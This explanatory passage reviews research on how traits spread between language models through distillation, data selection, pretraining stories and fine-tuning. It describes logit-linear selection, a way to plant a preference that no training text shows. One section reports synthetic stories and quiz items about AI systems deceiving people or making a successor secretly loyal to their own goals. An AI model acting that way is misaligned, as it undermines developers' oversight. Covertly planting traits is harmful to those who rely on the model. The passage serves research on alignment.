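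Distillation can also use the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its text. The student writes text, and the teacher gives its probabilities for each next token. With this method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Animal names carried part of the signal, since transfer fell sharply when Tang and colleagues removed them from the probabilities the student learned from. Text collected from the web doesn't include these probabilities, so this route matters for developers who distil a model directly.

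A student may also acquire a different trait from the one its teacher had. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, compared teachers instructed to love cats with teachers instructed to hate them. Students of the cat-loving teachers named a cat as the animal they loved in 42% of answers, and students of the cat-hating teachers did so in 39%, against 8% for the original model. When asked which animal they hated, two of the three students of cat-hating teachers almost never named a cat. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it. Still, since a value consists of being for or against something, a process that can turn a teacher's hatred into a student's love is a poor way to copy values.

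Skills and complex opinions pass from teacher to student less readily than preferences for an animal. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student became better at counting letters by training on a teacher's answers to unrelated requests, but stayed far below the teacher's accuracy of 97.6%. A student from another model family reached 9.5%, no better than before training. When Morgulis and Hewitt instructed teachers to hold opinions such as "AI is superior to humans", the students didn't pick them up. Altering the teachers' internal activity made such statements more probable in the students, but they remained unlikely.

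So traits can pass between models without being visible in the training data, but mainly between closely related models and often imperfectly. The experiments tested whether a preference passes from a teacher to its student, but not whether it then passes to the student's own students. If each step kept half of the excess preference, about 3% would remain after five steps. A developer who repeatedly fine-tunes one base model on output from its descendants has more reason to worry than one who trains a new model from scratch on the web.

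### Selecting for a trait that no text shows

Filters that select passages by their content miss hidden traits. If lists from a teacher that prefers owls and from a neutral teacher look equally good, a filter keeps both equally often, and the selection term of the Price equation is zero. The trait can still spread if developers choose the teacher for another reason, such as its skill at mathematics. Selection then acts on whole models, and the preference spreads with them.

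A filter can even introduce a preference by choosing among texts that don't express it. Feng and colleagues tested a method called *logit-linear selection*, which starts from existing pairs of a better answer r⁺ and a worse answer r⁻ to a prompt p. It scores each pair by how much a system prompt s, such as an instruction to love owls, increases the model's leaning towards the better answer:

w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

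Here π is the probability the model gives to an answer. If the better answer is normally three times as likely as the worse one, and six times as likely under the owl instruction, the score is log 2, or 0.69. Students trained on the highest-scoring pairs, including some from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, put more owls into their stories.

This complicates the test of absent forms. Here the choice of passages alone produced a preference that no passage showed, even though selection can't make a missing word appear. Someone who checked the training data only for owls would wrongly conclude that the model had supplied them itself. However, the method is designed to find such pairs, and an ordinary quality filter would presumably pick up a scoring model's biases much more weakly.

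### Stories about how AI behaves

A model can also learn behavior from text that describes it explicitly. The web contains many stories, articles and research papers in which AI systems deceive people or seek power. A model trained on them may learn that AI assistants act this way, and then do the same when someone addresses it as one.

To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One learned from ordinary text and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the team added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult situations. The AI systems chose the harmful action in one model's documents and the responsible action in the other's.

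The models then answered 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the questions. The table gives the share of harmful choices before the models had any training as assistants.

| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
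|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of responsible AI added | 9% | 6% |

The responsible stories had by far the largest effect, and that effect extended to situations the stories didn't cover. Adding this small, targeted set of stories did more than filtering out a much larger set of documents. The filter had flagged over 9% of the pretraining documents.

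The harmful stories are weaker evidence for a vicious circle in which reports of misbehaviour make the next model misbehave. They raised harmful choices by only 6 points, and not at all in other situations. Choosing at random would give 50%, so a score of 51% may reflect no consistent tendency rather than a bad one. However, Tice and colleagues report that other ways of adding such stories had a more lasting effect. Their error margins cover variation across eight versions of each prompt, not across repeated training runs. Picking an option in a quiz is also easier than behaving well during a long task.

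Language models wrote all of the added documents, so model output shaped a later model's behavior. The models did not need to share a base model for this to happen, because the documents stated what an AI should do and why. In the terms of the Price equation, removing the discussion of AI was selection among existing documents, while the added stories, like fresh human data, came from outside that set.

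### Which stage sets a model's opinions

The corpus can still influence a model's behaviour after developers train it to be an assistant. Tice and colleagues put all four models through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, while the one trained on responsible stories did so 9% of the time. The model trained on harmful stories ended up better than the ordinary one, so later training can also reverse which of two models behaves better.

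In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) looked at the same stages more closely. They trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, saving copies throughout. Each copy answered 550 questions on 11 contested subjects, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o judged how far each answer supported the position in question, opposed it or stayed neutral. People who checked a sample of these judgments agreed with them 92% of the time.

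Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. On immigration, training on WildChat raised neutrality in the smallest Llama's answers by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, raised support by 15 points and neutrality by only 1. These changes match the datasets, as 72.3% of the relevant passages in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

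WildChat's answers came from OpenAI's chatbot, mostly GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, so its neutrality passed to models from Meta and Alibaba through the visible content of its answers. Developers usually choose such datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not for the opinions they contain. If a dataset becomes popular because it produces useful assistants, the opinions in it spread too.

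The two studies disagree less than they seem to. WildChat and Alpaca contain passages on the subjects Bhatia and colleagues asked about. The safety examples that Tice and colleagues used in later training mostly concerned dangerous requests and toxic language, whereas their questions were about deception and power. Later training apparently overrides the pretraining data's influence on the subjects it covers and leaves more of that influence intact on others. Bhatia and colleagues didn't vary the pretraining data, so they can't say how much of its influence survived. The retraining experiments on political lean mostly used base models, and a developer's fine-tuning might well have hidden the slants they found.

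### Preference tuning as selection

Preference tuning, which uses chosen and rejected answers, resembles selection more closely than any other stage. Bhatia and colleagues tested three common methods on two standard datasets. Their figures are less clear-cut than their conclusion that the methods changed the models' opinions little or not at all. On abortion, no stance moved by more than 13 points, but on climate change the SimPO method raised support by 27 points and PPO raised it by 20. Those changes are larger than the ones Alpaca had produced on immigration.

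The paper attributes the generally small effect to the data, because the chosen and rejected answers in most pairs take nearly the same stance and differ in tone or length. If both answers express the same opinion, the selection term of the Price equation is zero, however strongly the method rewards the chosen answers.

To check, the team had another Qwen model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. The supporting answer was always preferred in one condition, and the opposing answer in the other. The experiments on grammar and news articles did not reverse the filter in this way. With DPO, the third method, support for immigration rose by 53 points when supporting answers were preferred. When opposing answers were preferred, the model moved towards opposition, but opposition did not become its main stance.

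Bhatia and colleagues attribute the incomplete reversal to DPO's comparison with the model's starting point. Selection could also produce an incomplete reversal if the favored stance started out rare. If tuning multiplies the odds of a stance by ten, a stance that starts at 50% reaches 91%, while one that starts at 5% reaches only 34%. Under either explanation, the model moved toward the stance the filter favored, as selection predicts.

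The training method mattered as much as the choice of answers. On the same pairs, SimPO raised support by 15 points, while PPO, which penalises a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, changed it by at most 2 points in either direction. PPO changed support more when the penalty was smaller.

However, only some of this is selection in the strict sense. A developer who picks among a model's own answers can only make existing opinions more or less common. Bhatia and colleagues' opposing answers came from a different model, and supervised fine-tuning can likewise supply answers that the trained model would hardly ever have written. Developers who add such answers alter what the model passes on, as in guided variation. They rarely write the answers themselves and often take them from other models, as Olmo 3's developers did with QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Even training meant to correct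 what a model took from its corpus can therefore pass on the habits of other models.
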